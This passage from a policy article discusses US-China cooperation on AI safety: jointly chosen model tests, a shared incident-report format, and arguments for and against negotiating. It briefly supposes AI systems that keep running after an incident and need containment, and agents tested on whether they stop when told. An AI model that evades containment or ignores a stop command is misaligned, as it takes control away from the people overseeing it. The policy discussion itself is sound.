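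Cai sets a condition that could be just as difficult to meet. China would not accept a passive role in a framework that the United States had defined alone, and it would object if AI security became an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. A jointly chosen test set would meet the first part better than an American one that China could only download. American officials would hesitate to share detailed tests of a model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons, since a developer could train on them. The first agreed tests would probably cover refusals, honesty and whether an agent stops when told.

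#### A shared incident report

A common format for incident reports is the closest of the three ideas to what the governments have already promised. It could cover what the system was, what it reached, whether it was still running, what the company had done to contain it and whom to call. The two governments would have to negotiate the threshold for sending a report, but the form itself could be public. Developers in Shenzhen or Seattle could then use it internally, as could companies in countries outside the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

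Companies may not want to fill in the form. According to Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a report of a failure makes everyone else safer, but it burdens the company that files it and may reveal a weakness to attackers. So each country would need to require the form by law and give some protection to companies that report honestly. Zhang and Du still think narrow cooperation on incidents is realistic, because neither country has to trust the other, share its models or slow down.

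#### The case against bargaining at all

Some Americans object to AI safety diplomacy with China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Kimmel also reports worries that China gains from long negotiations that change nothing, and that terms such as "secure and controllable" may refer to protecting the state from foreign technology rather than protecting users.

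Pressure also feeds the Chinese suspicion that talk of safety is a way of holding China back. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for keeping the restrictions on chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

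The Carnegie Endowment discusses the opposite approach, a trade of "chips for safety" in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese commitments. This would give China a strong incentive to agree, but the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered if China broke its commitments. Kimmel would keep export controls out of the safety talks and leave them to the economic channels, but that separation is hard to maintain while Bessent and He run both.

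Bad faith would do less damage to an agreement based on open tools. If China agreed to a set of public tests and then reported false scores, the United States would have lost little beyond its negotiators' time. It would still have the tests and could run them on every model whose weights Chinese companies publish.
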